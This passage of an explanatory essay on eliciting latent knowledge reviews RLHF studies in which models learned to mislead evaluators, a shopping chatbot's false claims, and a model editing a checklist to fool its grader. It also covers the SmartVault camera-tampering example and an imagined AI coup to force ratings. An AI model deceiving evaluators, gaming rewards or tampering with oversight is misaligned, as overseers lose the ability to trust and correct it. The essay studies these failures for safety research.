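| Share of wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. For right-or-wrong outputs like these, the average overestimation error *E*⁺ is the probability that an output is wrong and the evaluator approves it. Wen and colleagues calculated the table's last row only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise isn't just because the model failed on different questions.

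After RLHF, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator tried.

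Carelessness doesn't explain the results. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people much less often.

### What the replication found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in the code for the question-answering task. The training pipeline cut each story off after 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although the stories average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the correct answer for 88.6% of the training examples. The reward models received none of the story. The model usually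 lacked the text it needed to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised that answer, so training could reward little besides sounding right.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which reward went up and accuracy went slightly down. Their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 8B because it can take in longer texts, changed the reward model's prompt, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

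They also cut the text again while keeping the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn the task, but this test doesn't support their stronger claim that it entirely explains the reward hacking. The change of model or prompts must have mattered too. They had enough computing time for only a few runs, and they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

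The programming result has held up better so far, mainly because nobody in this exchange tested it as thoroughly. Chandna and colleagues found that the pipeline truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This might have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and his co-authors said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that many developers cut off long inputs. They still considered the misleading behaviour unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line. This defence is reasonable for a study of how weak supervision fails, but less convincing for a claim about standard RLHF, since a developer who wanted correct answers would normally let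 the reward model read the story.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on their users' reactions. But they question how strongly the incentive operates when developers train on the judgments of paid annotators, and the story experiment now provides little evidence about that.

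### Feedback before and after the consequences appear

Evaluators may also misjudge an answer because they have to guess its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. A customer who rates a conversation as soon as it ends is partly rating how well she expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation without improving the purchase.

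The method they propose, "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. In the experiment, a larger language model played a customer who talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy, and compared the service with that of another shop. Some chatbots learned from comparisons the simulated customer made straight after the conversation, and others from comparisons it made after finding out whether the product had the feature it needed. The researchers scored each purchase separately. A product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, with a lower score for overpaying if price mattered to the customer.

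With immediate feedback, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose during training while the real value of its purchases fell below zero. The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, using answers the chatbots had generated in advance.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
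| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People felt about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at the end of the conversation. But the chatbot trained on immediate feedback made false claims in eight of the ten shopping scenarios, while the other made none.

This method and MONA's fit different situations, though they seem to contradict each other. In MONA, the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, judging actions beforehand prevented reward hacking. In the shop, the customer learns a fact from the outcome that the chatbot can't change, such as the resolution of the television she bought, whereas in the camera task the agent could interfere with what the overseers see later. Liang and colleagues guard against interference by generating the outcome separately from what the chatbot said. But if a simulation of the vault showed the overseers only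 the future camera picture, they would still see a diamond. They would need the simulation to show, in a form they could understand, whether the diamond was really there.

### Which of these models knew better?

ELK can recover a fact only if the model has it. A mistaken model has no better answer to give, although it might be able to report that it is guessing.

The shopping chatbot is the clearest case of a model that had the right information. In one example, its instructions listed three televisions, all with 4K resolution. A customer asked for 8K, and the chatbot trained on immediate feedback replied that two of the three had it. The customer bought one. The same base model, trained with hindsight, correctly answered that none did, so a model of this kind could read and use the list. But training might have taught the first chatbot to ignore the list, rather than to read it and say something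 else.

In the story experiment, the model usually didn't know the answer because it had seen too little of the story to find it. The evaluators had the whole story but not much time to use it. The model may still have had some internal sign that it was making up a quotation, which would be worth extracting. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance. The probe may have been poor, or the model may have had no knowledge of its error for a probe to find.

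A 2024 study by Denison and colleagues is closer to the vault example. As Lang and Forré describe it, a language model edited a file so that its simulated evaluator, which didn't notice the edit, believed a checklist was complete. It is hard to see how a model could change the right entries without using the information that the work wasn't done. But the experimenters had deliberately built rewards that were easy to exploit, so the result shows that a model can learn to do this, but not how often ordinary training would teach it.

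In the shopping case too, behaviour alone leaves slight doubt about whether the chatbot knew each television's resolution. A more direct check would be to ask it for the resolutions outside a sales conversation.

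## What would the overseers ask, and how would the answers change what they approve?

Christiano and colleagues limit ELK to questions that already mean something to the person asking, and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. They call this task narrow elicitation. For example, a customer who asks whether a television has 8K resolution knows what she is asking, and the answer is either yes or no.

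The standard they set for the answers is also modest. The model must not give one answer when it unambiguously "knows" that another is better. A model that has no information about where the diamond is can meet this standard and still answer wrongly.

### Asking why the picture looks good

The most useful questions are about what causes the picture on the screen. Suppose a predicted video shows people who look safe and seem to be living normal lives. The overseers have an ordinary explanation in mind, in which the AI looked after these people and working sensors recorded them. Christiano and colleagues want to tell this explanation apart from others that would produce the same video:

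- The data may not come from the camera.
- The light detectors inside the camera may have failed.
- The camera may work but point at a moving picture of a person.
- It may be filming machines that look like people.
- The people may be real, but actors who have learned to seem happy.
- The original people may still be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

The list starts at the screen and works backwards. The vault's overseers could likewise ask whether the signal comes from the camera, whether the camera is filming the pedestal, and whether the stone on it is the one that was there yesterday. A guard who visits the vault and writes a report is one more sensor, so the overseers could also ask whether she wrote the report herself. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates her and writes it in her place.

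All these alternatives look normal only because someone worked to make them look that way. A moving picture, for example, could show almost anything, so it shows a person going about her day only if somebody made it do so. A real diamond, by contrast, looks the same from one minute to the next because nothing has happened to it.

Asking for the cause also helps when a simpler question has no clear answer. Suppose an overseer asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago, but the model represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, in which nothing strictly stays the same. The model should still answer yes, because "it's the same chair" is her explanation of why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05.

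Suppose someone took the chair away at 7:05 and left a carefully matched one in its place. If the model told her that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, the model would be wrong. That explanation would also be plainly false if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, even though people might argue about whether the result is still the same chair.

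If an answer is still unclear, the overseers can ask about an earlier cause. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI makes a strawberry from scratch. It may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but it certainly didn't grow on a strawberry plant. If the AI has also made something that might count as a plant, the overseers can ask which seed it grew from, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

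### What the overseers don't ask

The overseers don't ask whether the model is lying or what it is trying to do, because they would then need some account of what it means for a model to have an intention.

They also don't ask how the tampering works, since the explanation might involve technology they have never heard of. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance" as an explanation of how a matching chair got there, as long as the model doesn't say that it is the old chair and that nothing has happened to it.

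Narrow elicitation also doesn't require the model to teach people new concepts. If overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, a model that knows about viruses doesn't have to explain them. Ideally it would say "miasma" when flu spreads at a party, because the overseers use the word for whatever makes people fall ill together, and not when someone has poisoned the guests. But their idea of miasma is too vague to settle every case, so a wrong answer here wouldn't count as a clear failure of ELK.

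Because of this modesty, the model can fail to report an influence that people would have put down to chance, even if it matters years later. Suppose that tiny machines in Bob's brain influence what he says. Alice asks him to pick a random number from 1 to 10, and the machines make him say 7. If she asks the model why he chose 7, "randomness" is an acceptable answer, because she had no better explanation in mind. But if she asks Bob for the capital of France and a machine supplies "Paris", the model can't say that he remembered it from school, because that is a false claim about his memory.

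The overseers can also accept the trap, even though none of them can follow its thousands of commands and the model may be unable to explain why they work. The diamond is still on the pedestal, and light from it still reaches a working camera. The overseers only need to tell "the diamond is safe for reasons you don't understand" from "the diamond is gone, but it appears on screen for reasons you don't understand", and they don't need to understand the reasons in either case.

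### Rating the plan together with the answers

In the original SmartVault, people judged only the predicted video. With a reporter, they see the action sequence *a*, the predicted video *P*(*c*, *a*) and the reporter's answers *R*(*c*, *a*), and they give one rating to all of it:

*J*(*a*, *P*(*c*, *a*), *R*(*c*, *a*))

The overseers still need to see the actions, because they may recognise a step that makes no sense. They also need the video, because it may show something nobody thought to ask about, such as a fire in the next room. The answers help them judge whether to believe the video.

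Honest answers add to the overseers' information, so approval becomes E[*U*(*a*) | *I_H*, *R*(*c*, *a*)] in the earlier notation. If the answers cover everything the model knows that affects the score, the gap between expected approval and expected value disappears.

Suppose the vault's overseers ask, for each plan, whether the camera will be filming the pedestal and how likely the diamond is to be there. The table shows the answers to the camera question and the resulting scores, using the same invented numbers as before.

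| Plan | Score from the camera alone | Honest answer: is the camera filming the pedestal? | Score with honest answers | Human simulator's answer | Score with the human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the door | 0.80 | Yes | 0.80 | Yes | 0.80 |
| Trap the robber | 0.95 | Yes | 0.95 | Yes | 0.95 |
| Put up a picture | 0.99 | No | 0.05 | Yes | 0.99 |

With honest answers, the overseers choose the trap again. They don't need the exact probability for the picture, because they would make the same choice if they rejected every plan that got a "no".

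A human simulator puts the picture back on top, because it tells the overseers only what they would have believed anyway. (How training could produce such a reporter is a separate problem.)

A human simulator that people trust can be worse than no reporter. Without a reporter, the overseers would bar the door if they put a large enough penalty on plans they couldn't follow. If they drop that penalty because the reporter's answers reassure them, they choose the picture instead, and the diamond's chance of surviving falls from 0.80 to 0.05.

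Suppose the reporter is honest with probability *h* and is otherwise a human simulator. If the overseers rely on it, they will approve the trap if it is honest and the picture if it isn't, so the diamond survives with probability 0.95*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*). This is better than the 0.80 they get from barring the door only if *h* is above about 0.83. They could accept a less reliable reporter if their fallback plan were worse, and would probably want *h* to be well above this threshold if losing the diamond were a catastrophe.

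### Three uses for the ratings

Developers could use the ratings to train a policy directly, as in RLHF but with better-informed raters. The policy proposes an action, the predictor forecasts the video, the reporter answers the overseers' questions, and the overseers rate the result.

In the SmartVault, the evaluator would learn to predict the new ratings, and the search procedure, or planner, would use those predictions to choose a plan. The evaluator needs the reporter's answers as input for every plan the search considers, including many that no person will ever see. Christiano and colleagues describe the search as brute force for simplicity, but a practical planner might use a learned policy or learned rules of thumb to select which plans to examine. Those would be models with latent knowledge of their own, and the developers would want honest reports from each of them.

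The overseers could also use the answers only to veto plans. The planner would search for a plan that scores well by some other measure, such as the camera picture, and the overseers would then question the reporter about that plan. They would reject it if the answer was bad.

A veto puts less pressure on the reporter. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, discusses AI systems that help train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit its helper if the helper supplies the training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. It is less likely to do so if it is optimising for something largely independent of the helper's output. The risk also depends on the main system's capability and its computing power for finding an exploit.

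The drawback is that a veto stops bad plans but doesn't find good ones. A planner that ranks plans by the camera picture will propose the photograph before the trap. If the overseers reject the photograph and ask for the next plan, that plan might also fool the camera. If they keep rejecting plans until one passes, they are searching for a plan that gets past the reporter, only more slowly. A veto keeps its advantage if the overseers respond to a rejection by stopping to investigate, or by doing something they understand, such as barring the door.

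### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose the reporter catches 9,999 out of every 10,000 tampering plans. A test on 1,000 such plans would have about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. But the vault's search may consider far more plans than that. Ten possible commands at each of eight steps already give 100 million action sequences, so the search could easily come across a million ways to tamper with the camera.

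If the reporter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each of those plans, about 100 of them will pass. The table assumes that the misses are independent.

| Tampering plans considered | Expected number that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost certain |

Missing a single tampering plan is enough to do the harm. If each tampering plan has a 0.99 probability of making the camera show a diamond, any that passes will score higher than the trap, which scores 0.95. Suppose 10,000 sound plans also pass. If the vault picked an approved plan at random, it would choose tampering about 1% of the time. But its search picks the plan with the highest score, so if no sound plan scores above 0.99, it chooses tampering every time.

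For the reporter to have only a 1% chance of missing even one of a million tampering plans, it could miss only about one in 100 million, a rate too low for any ordinary test to confirm.

In practice, the reporter's mistakes would probably not be independent. The million plans might all be variations on one trick, in which case the reporter might catch all of them or none. Such correlation makes the chance of at least one miss smaller than the table suggests, but when the reporter does fail, the search has many bad plans to choose from. Developers could also search through fewer plans, but they might then never find the trap.

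The calculation helps explain why ARC wants the reporter to answer honestly whenever the model knows the truth, however strange the plan. Such a reporter could still be wrong about a plan, but only because the model was wrong. A high average score on a test set doesn't show that a reporter will always be honest in this way, because the search doesn't choose plans the way the testers did.

### Answers that come too late

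The overseers need the reporter's answers before the vault does anything they can't undo. If they learn about the photograph only after the robber has left, the diamond is already gone, though developers can still use the answer to train the next version of the vault.

In the simplified SmartVault, the system commits to its whole action sequence at once, so the overseers ask all their questions beforehand. Christiano and colleagues point out that a more realistic system would take some actions, observe what happened and plan again. The overseers could then approve one stage at a time. This gives them more chances to catch a mistake, but only if the earlier stages leave them able to act on what they learn. For example, before approving a stage that opens the vault's control panel, they would want to know whether they could still shut the system down afterwards and whether the reporter would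 still be working.

### What the model itself does not know

ELK can recover only what the model knows, and a predictor might forecast every frame of the video correctly without knowing where the diamond is. Researchers discussing ELK have described a "lazy" predictor that could do this. A plan might permanently replace the camera's signal with a false one that shows the room as if nothing had happened. The real diamond's position would then no longer affect the screen, so tracking it would not help the predictor forecast the video. To save computation, the predictor might reuse the part of its model that represented the real diamond to represent the one in the false signal. If overseers then asked whether the diamond was on the pedestal, an honest reporter might say yes, whatever had happened to the real diamond.

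The overseers could avoid this mistake by asking whether the screen still shows the room. The predictor must have worked out that it doesn't, or it would still be keeping track of the diamond. This is another reason to ask why the picture looks good as well as whether the diamond is there.

The researchers worried that the same problem could recur one step earlier. Suppose a plan builds a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can expect the screen to keep looking normal without knowing what the second AI will do, much as a chess player can expect to lose to a grandmaster without foreseeing the moves. The predictor might never work out whether the second AI tampers with the camera, so the overseers would have to ask whether the plan builds something that could. In each example, some question would have exposed the problem, but there is no proof that a fixed list of questions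 covers every case.

One defence of ELK is that a model can't carry out a treacherous plan using information it doesn't have. This is more convincing if the same model chooses the plan and predicts the result. If the planner is separate, its reasons for choosing a sequence of commands may be missing from the predictor. Similarly, a teacher who has only a copied essay may be unable to tell where it came from, although the student knows. The proposed remedy is to let the reporter read the planner's internal state too, or to build the planner, predictor and reporter as small parts on top of one large shared network.

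### Turner's objection to optimising against an evaluator

Even if the reporter answers honestly, the planner still looks for whatever gets the highest evaluation. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people shouldn't build agents like this at all. In a common design he described, an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" scores them. If the actor does aim for the highest possible score, it will look for plans that the grader overrates as well as plans that are good. The people who built it then have to keep the grader from being exploited by their own actor.

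In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner illustrates this with a mother whose child misbehaves at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. If he cares about her evaluation, he has a reason to find behaviour that fools his idea of her judgment. If he cares about working hard, he may still misjudge what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for such mistakes.

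Making the grader more intelligent doesn't remove the incentive. Turner's follow-up essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that an agent doesn't care about diamonds if it cares only about how many diamonds an extremely smart person thinks a plan will produce. He thought there was about a 95% chance that nobody would train a grader secure against an equally able actor, and about a 90% chance even if the grader was reasonably smarter than the actor. His list of designs to abandon included asking an ELK reporter whether the diamond is in the room and then optimising for a yes.

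The objection applies to the SmartVault even though the vault scores predicted futures with its current evaluator. Scoring this way gives no extra credit to a plan to take over the evaluator later, but it still rewards a plan that misleads the current evaluator.

Turner treated rewarding an agent during training as separate from his objection, because the reward changes how the agent thinks and the agent need not end up wanting the reward. He thought approval-directed agents, which choose single actions by expected approval, would have little trouble of this kind if they had few actions to choose from. But if an action could be three paragraphs of English, he expected a smart agent to find text that manipulated its overseer.

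### Replies to Turner

A commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* argued that planning is too useful to give up, so somebody has to find out how to get its benefits safely. Turner answered that he didn't want to avoid planning. He objected to optimising the output of a grader that values diamonds when the agent could value diamonds itself. Another researcher thought this distinction was less helpful for new tasks, because an AI with no human behaviour to imitate and no reliable reward to learn from has to plan using its model of the world, and it needs some learned measure of which results are good.

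Critics also pointed out that the comparison with the two children assumes the mother succeeds, whereas nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the values they intend. An agent with slightly wrong values of its own wouldn't try to fool a grader, but it might compete with people for resources to use on the wrong thing. If both designs are imperfect, it isn't obvious which is more dangerous. One researcher who favoured building the values in granted this, and said only that building them in seemed more promising on balance.

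Another reply was that people often don't know what they want an AI to value. They may want it to do one piece of scientific work and nothing else, or to help them think through what they want. Either goal is hard to build into an agent as a value, like a love of diamonds, and judging proposals one at a time may be easier.

Turner's objection seems right about the incentive, and the search-pressure calculation shows how little evaluation error it takes for a powerful search to go wrong. But the objection is less convincing as a reason to reject every use of evaluations, because a planner that compares ten plans is much less likely to run into such an error than one that examines a hundred million.

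Honest answers address part of the objection. The photograph was attractive because the predictor knew something the overseers didn't, and a reporter that answers honestly about every plan removes that advantage. The planner can still exploit mistakes in the predictor, errors in the learned evaluator's scores, and descriptions or videos that distort people's judgment. The reporter doesn't change what the planner searches for, so developers who accept Turner's argument would prefer to use the answers in training or as a veto.

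The overseers would still need honest answers if they took Turner's advice and tried to train an agent that values diamonds. They could start by rewarding it whenever it touches a diamond, but they would have to know whether it had touched one. If they also rewarded it for photographs that they mistook for diamonds, it might learn to value photographs.

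## How could people judge consequences they do not yet understand?

When the vault's overseers learn that a plan will lose the diamond, they know the plan is bad. Many plans would be harder to judge, even if the AI answered questions honestly. For example, an AI might propose something that changes how people live for the next hundred years, and overseers who knew exactly what would happen might still not know whether they wanted it.

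People could ask the model how good the consequences would be, but Christiano and colleagues consider this far outside narrow elicitation, which is limited to unambiguous questions. To judge the distant future, people may need facts that narrow answers can't convey and concepts that nobody has yet. For example, they might need new concepts to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. Even a direct translator can't give people an answer they have no terms for.

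"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" offers an alternative called indirect normativity, which relies on the judgments people would reach later. The paper presents it as a rough illustration of why narrow answers might be enough to guide a powerful AI, and doesn't claim that it would necessarily turn out well in this form.

Under this proposal, people only need to recognise a future in which they are safe and have time to become wiser. They can do this with concepts they already have, such as being alive, healthy and fed. If a future is so strange that nobody can tell whether the people in it are alive or healthy, Christiano and colleagues take this as a sign that something has already gone wrong. The overseers can then reject that future without settling the question.

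### Choosing who decides

An AI system that is considering many actions can forecast a possible world for each one. Most of these worlds contain people who could take over the decision, including tomorrow's versions of the overseer. Ignoring chance for now, the procedure has five steps:

1. The overseer looks at what would happen to each of these people over the next day or so. She asks narrow questions, such as whether a person has eaten and whether she really is as she appears on camera.
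2. She picks the person whose decisions she would trust most. Call this delegate *H*₁.
3. The model predicts whom *H*₁ would pick from the same set of possible worlds, given the same kind of answers. This is *H*₂.
4. The model continues in this way through *H*₃, *H*₄ and so on, for a long time.
5. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like most.

Nobody has to live through this chain before the AI acts, because the overseer makes the first choice herself and the model predicts the later ones. She will usually choose a version of herself from the near future, but she can choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. She could also have two AI systems debate the choice, with each supporting its claims by asking the model narrow questions.

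Christiano and colleagues begin with a choice between two possible versions of the overseer tomorrow, one who was fed and one who missed a meal. To see how this could lead to a decision about the distant future, suppose an AI has to decide today whether to mine a moon where explorers have found a strange organism. Mining would wipe the organisms out, and the overseer, Anna, has no idea whether they matter morally. The rest of the chain is invented:

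- On Monday, Anna compares two possible Tuesdays. If the AI locks the door tonight, she gets her dinner, and if it doesn't, she misses a meal. She picks the Anna who was fed.
- The model predicts how that Anna would choose between two possible Wednesdays. She could spend the afternoon with a biologist who has studied the organisms, or she could spend it ill in bed. She picks the afternoon with the biologist.
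- Many steps later, the model forecasts an Anna who has thought about the organisms for years, with help from other people and better tools. It predicts whether she would have wanted the AI to mine the moon.

The model may be unable to predict what she will conclude, but it can often predict that she would want the choice. Suppose she would value mining the moon today at 1 if the organisms don't matter and −10 if they do. If the model waits, she can still mine later, which she would value at 0.9 if the organisms don't matter, or leave the moon alone, which she would value at 0. If there is a 50% chance that the organisms matter, mining today has an expected value of −4.5 and waiting has an expected value of 0.45. Mining today is better only if that chance is below about 1%.

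Christiano and colleagues therefore don't expect an AI to predict the opinions of distant people in any detail. They think it could do well enough by keeping people safe, gaining influence that those people could use in many ways, and waiting for them to work out what they want.

### What the proposal assumes

The proposal depends on four assumptions:

- An AI can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while it carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
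- People are content for AI systems mostly to wait until they have worked out what is good. In the meantime, the systems take care of the basics according to present moral views, and this doesn't stop them from gaining resources.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what they will say later.
- The people involved are basically reasonable, and can reason about their situation at least as well as the proposal's own arguments require.

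The AI has to gain influence because it may be competing with other systems that seek power for their own purposes. If no AI could affect the distant future, the AI could concentrate on people's immediate needs. But a power-seeking AI would have to work out how its actions today affect the resources of its future copies, and how those copies would pass resources on to later ones. Christiano and colleagues hope an equally capable AI could use the same reasoning for people's benefit. They think it would also need to understand what people mean by "safe" and how people want to develop, but they expect this to be a fairly small addition.

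The assumption that keeping people safe takes few resources may be the hardest to defend. If a rival system can gain an advantage by risking people's lives, an AI that keeps everyone fed and safe may fall behind. The last delegate might then have excellent judgment but little power to act on it.

Mistakes could also add up along the chain. Choosing a new delegate every day for 30 years takes about 11,000 steps. If each step had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of making at least one would be about two in three. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk because people already face it without AI. What someone does today affects who she will be tomorrow, and she has to trust her future self to choose well. People could still change as slowly and carefully as they do now. They could even delegate to a machine if they trusted it more, though the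 main aim is to keep cautious people from losing out to reckless ones.

### Why the judges must not live in the world they judge

Asking the people in each possible future how happy they are with it would be simpler, but an AI could then score well by changing the people. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this incentive with Cakey, an imaginary AI trained to make cakes that people rate from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 for the rest of time. A less violent AI could persuade people to be pleased with whatever they got, which might be much easier than, say, earning money for them in a competitive economy.

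The proposal avoids this by having a person from one possible future judge a different future. Suppose an AI manages Anna's savings. It can invest them well, which she will rate 7, or lose most of them and persuade her that she never needed the money, which she will rate 10. If each Anna rates her own world, the AI gets a higher rating by losing the money. If the Anna with the good investments rates both worlds, she might give them 7 and 2, and making the other Anna more cheerful about her losses wouldn't raise the 2.

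The judge learns about the other world by asking today's model what it predicts, just as the vault's overseers ask about a plan before anyone carries it out. She may want different things from the people who live in that world, which Christiano and colleagues count among several serious complications.

The separation can also fail without anyone noticing. If the other world has unfamiliar technology, customs and beliefs, the judge may not understand it and may simply go by how happy its people seem. Her rating then depends on people the AI could have manipulated. The same is true if she sees only reports written by that world's inhabitants. She needs to understand enough of what is happening there to be able to disagree with them.

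### The paperclip advertisement

The judge herself could be manipulated. When Anna looks at herself a day ahead, she can see that she has eaten and that nobody has shot her, but she may not see that a clever acquaintance has talked her into a position she wouldn't really endorse. Christiano and colleagues describe a more exotic case, in which she catches a virus that has few visible effects at first but eventually changes her values completely.

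A reporter that gives honest narrow answers might not flag either case, because it may treat influences that Anna has no concept of as chance.

Christiano and colleagues describe a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible and chooses a ten-second advertisement to show someone, say, Anna. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She can look back over those years without finding anything wrong. An AI that relies on her later judgment will conclude that the advertisement led to a great outcome and that the AI should help make paperclips.

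Their remedy relies on such manipulation being rare unless somebody has chosen it carefully. Anna could have seen many other advertisements, and beforehand she doesn't care which one she sees. Suppose there are 1,000, and only the marketer's would make her a paperclip enthusiast. The 999 possible Annas who see the others rate a future full of paperclips at −1, while the enthusiast rates it at +1. The average rating is −0.998, so the AI shouldn't help bring that future about. Anna doesn't need to know how the advertisement works, or even that anyone has manipulated her.

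A good argument could be just as rare. Suppose only one of 1,000 books would correctly change Anna's mind about something important, and she can't tell beforehand which one. Averaging would discount what she learned from that book. Averaging would do less harm if she could at least tell which authors or teachers are worth learning from, because she would no longer be indifferent between the books.

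People discussing the proposal have suggested a similar approach, in which judges decide in advance which influences they do want. This may be hard, because people form their views partly by talking to others who are competing to persuade them, and it isn't always clear which of those influences they would want to keep.

A more ambitious reporter could report to Anna whether anything she wouldn't approve of had influenced her decision. Christiano and colleagues would rather find another solution, because the training methods they have explored for narrow questions probably couldn't produce such a reporter.

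### Counterfactuals, chance and rare conditions

To average over the 1,000 advertisements, the model has to predict what Anna would have thought if she had seen a different one. This is fairly easy if the model is choosing the advertisement, because it is already comparing the options. It is harder if the marketer is choosing, because the model has to consider what else the marketer might have done. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that such counterfactual questions will remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow elicitation.

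An AI can't protect Anna from a marketer if it never considers that there might be one. More likely, it will know that somebody may be trying to influence her but be unable to list the advertisements the marketer considered. The hope is that it can use the same reasoning that predicts his influence to estimate roughly what she would have thought without him. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible but far from certain.

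Even without an adversary, the delegation chain depends on answers to conditional questions. For example, the model may have to predict how Anna would answer next week if the AI took one action now and another in a few days. It isn't clear that developers can expect answers to such questions, although any agent that plans far ahead must consider them at least implicitly.

Another difficulty is that Anna can't choose one particular future self, because each action leads to a range of possible selves with different probabilities. Suppose that after some action there is a 90% chance that she will prefer a quiet life and a 10% chance that she will prefer a risky one. The next choice then has to combine both preferences, and someone must decide how much weight to give the less likely self if she feels much more strongly. Christiano and colleagues believe there is an answer but don't give one.

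A delegate may also find that none of her options is good. Perhaps the AI has no way to get her food for the night, and she wishes it had acted differently a week earlier. An AI deciding what to do today ought to take such future wishes into account. But this lets later people influence the comparison of earlier actions, which brings back some of the problems of manipulation.

Finally, the averaging rule could reject conditions that people need to think well. Christiano and colleagues imagine that slight changes to the air would drive people mad, too gradually for an observer to notice. If the AI considers many possible atmospheres, people go mad in all but a narrow range that includes the normal one. Averaging would then treat madness as the proper result of careful thought.

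Christiano and colleagues suggest relying on the average unless there is a good reason not to. One such reason is that a situation closely resembles the conditions people are adapted to, which supports the normal air but not the marketer's advertisement. The AI shouldn't simply favour whatever would happen if it did nothing, because the marketer may already have arranged that outcome. Identifying which new conditions are dangerous would still take judgment, and the AI might have to introduce changes slowly or shield people from some of them. They see this more as a general challenge of rapid technological change than as an alignment problem.

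### Is keeping people safe like keeping a diamond safe?

The vault succeeds if the diamond stays exactly as it is, but people should be able to learn, grow old and change their minds. People can also be harmed in many more ways than a diamond can, so there are more questions an overseer could forget to ask. Even in the vault, overseers might have to ask about more than where the diamond is, as the example of the lazy predictor showed.

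*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a November 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center, acknowledges that realistic situations in which people appear to be safe are the ones that ultimately matter. It predicts that the account of these situations will be similar to that of the diamond, but omits the details.

The comparison is fairly convincing for physical safety. Whether Anna is alive, has eaten and can leave the room is about as clear as whether a diamond is on a pedestal. If an answer is unclear, the reporter could flag it, and the overseers could reject the plan. But overseers who applied this rule strictly would sometimes reject changes that people want. For example, narrow questions should reveal dangers such as tiny computers controlling someone's neurons, but a medical implant that restored speech after a stroke might work in a similar way.

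The diamond example is a poor guide to changes in what people value, because a diamond has no opinions that somebody could manipulate. Even if a reporter worked perfectly in the vault, people would still need the averaging rule to handle the paperclip advertisement.

### Could a model simply report what people want?

A researcher argued in 2022 that developers might not need the delegation chain if a reporter could answer much broader questions. The argument starts with a model trained only to predict the world. To predict what people will do, a very good model would presumably have to represent what they want. Developers could elicit that knowledge, turn it into a utility function, and train an agent to maximize it. This might be easier than teaching an AI human values directly, because developers can check predictions against what happens but can't check a formula meant to describe human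 values that way.

According to this argument, anyone who is very optimistic about ELK should also be optimistic about outer alignment, the problem of finding an objective that reflects what people value. But the approach requires a reporter that can convey something as complex and vaguely defined as human values. The researcher who proposed the approach called it a pipe dream and didn't expect it to work.

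Narrow elicitation would tell developers about things like cameras and missed meals, but they would still have to turn those answers into an objective. Indirect normativity is one way to do this. The same researcher found it pretty crazy but not obviously impossible, and thought someone might find a less crazy way. On this more modest version of the argument, someone can be confident about narrow elicitation and still doubt that it will lead to a good objective.

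The assumption that a good predictor represents human values may also be wrong. People may act mostly on short-term rules of thumb and give inconsistent answers about which outcomes they prefer. Or their values may be impossible to infer without a detailed understanding of the brain, which a model might not need to predict behaviour.

Critics objected that an agent trained on the right objective might still learn to pursue something else. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin learned instead to go to the end of the level. A more capable agent might behave well until it had a chance to seize power. The argument's proponent replied that he had meant only outer alignment, which doesn't cover this danger. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own plan. They expect methods that solve ELK to help with this danger too, since in both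 cases training has to favour an honest model over a dishonest one that scores equally well.

### Wants that people would not endorse

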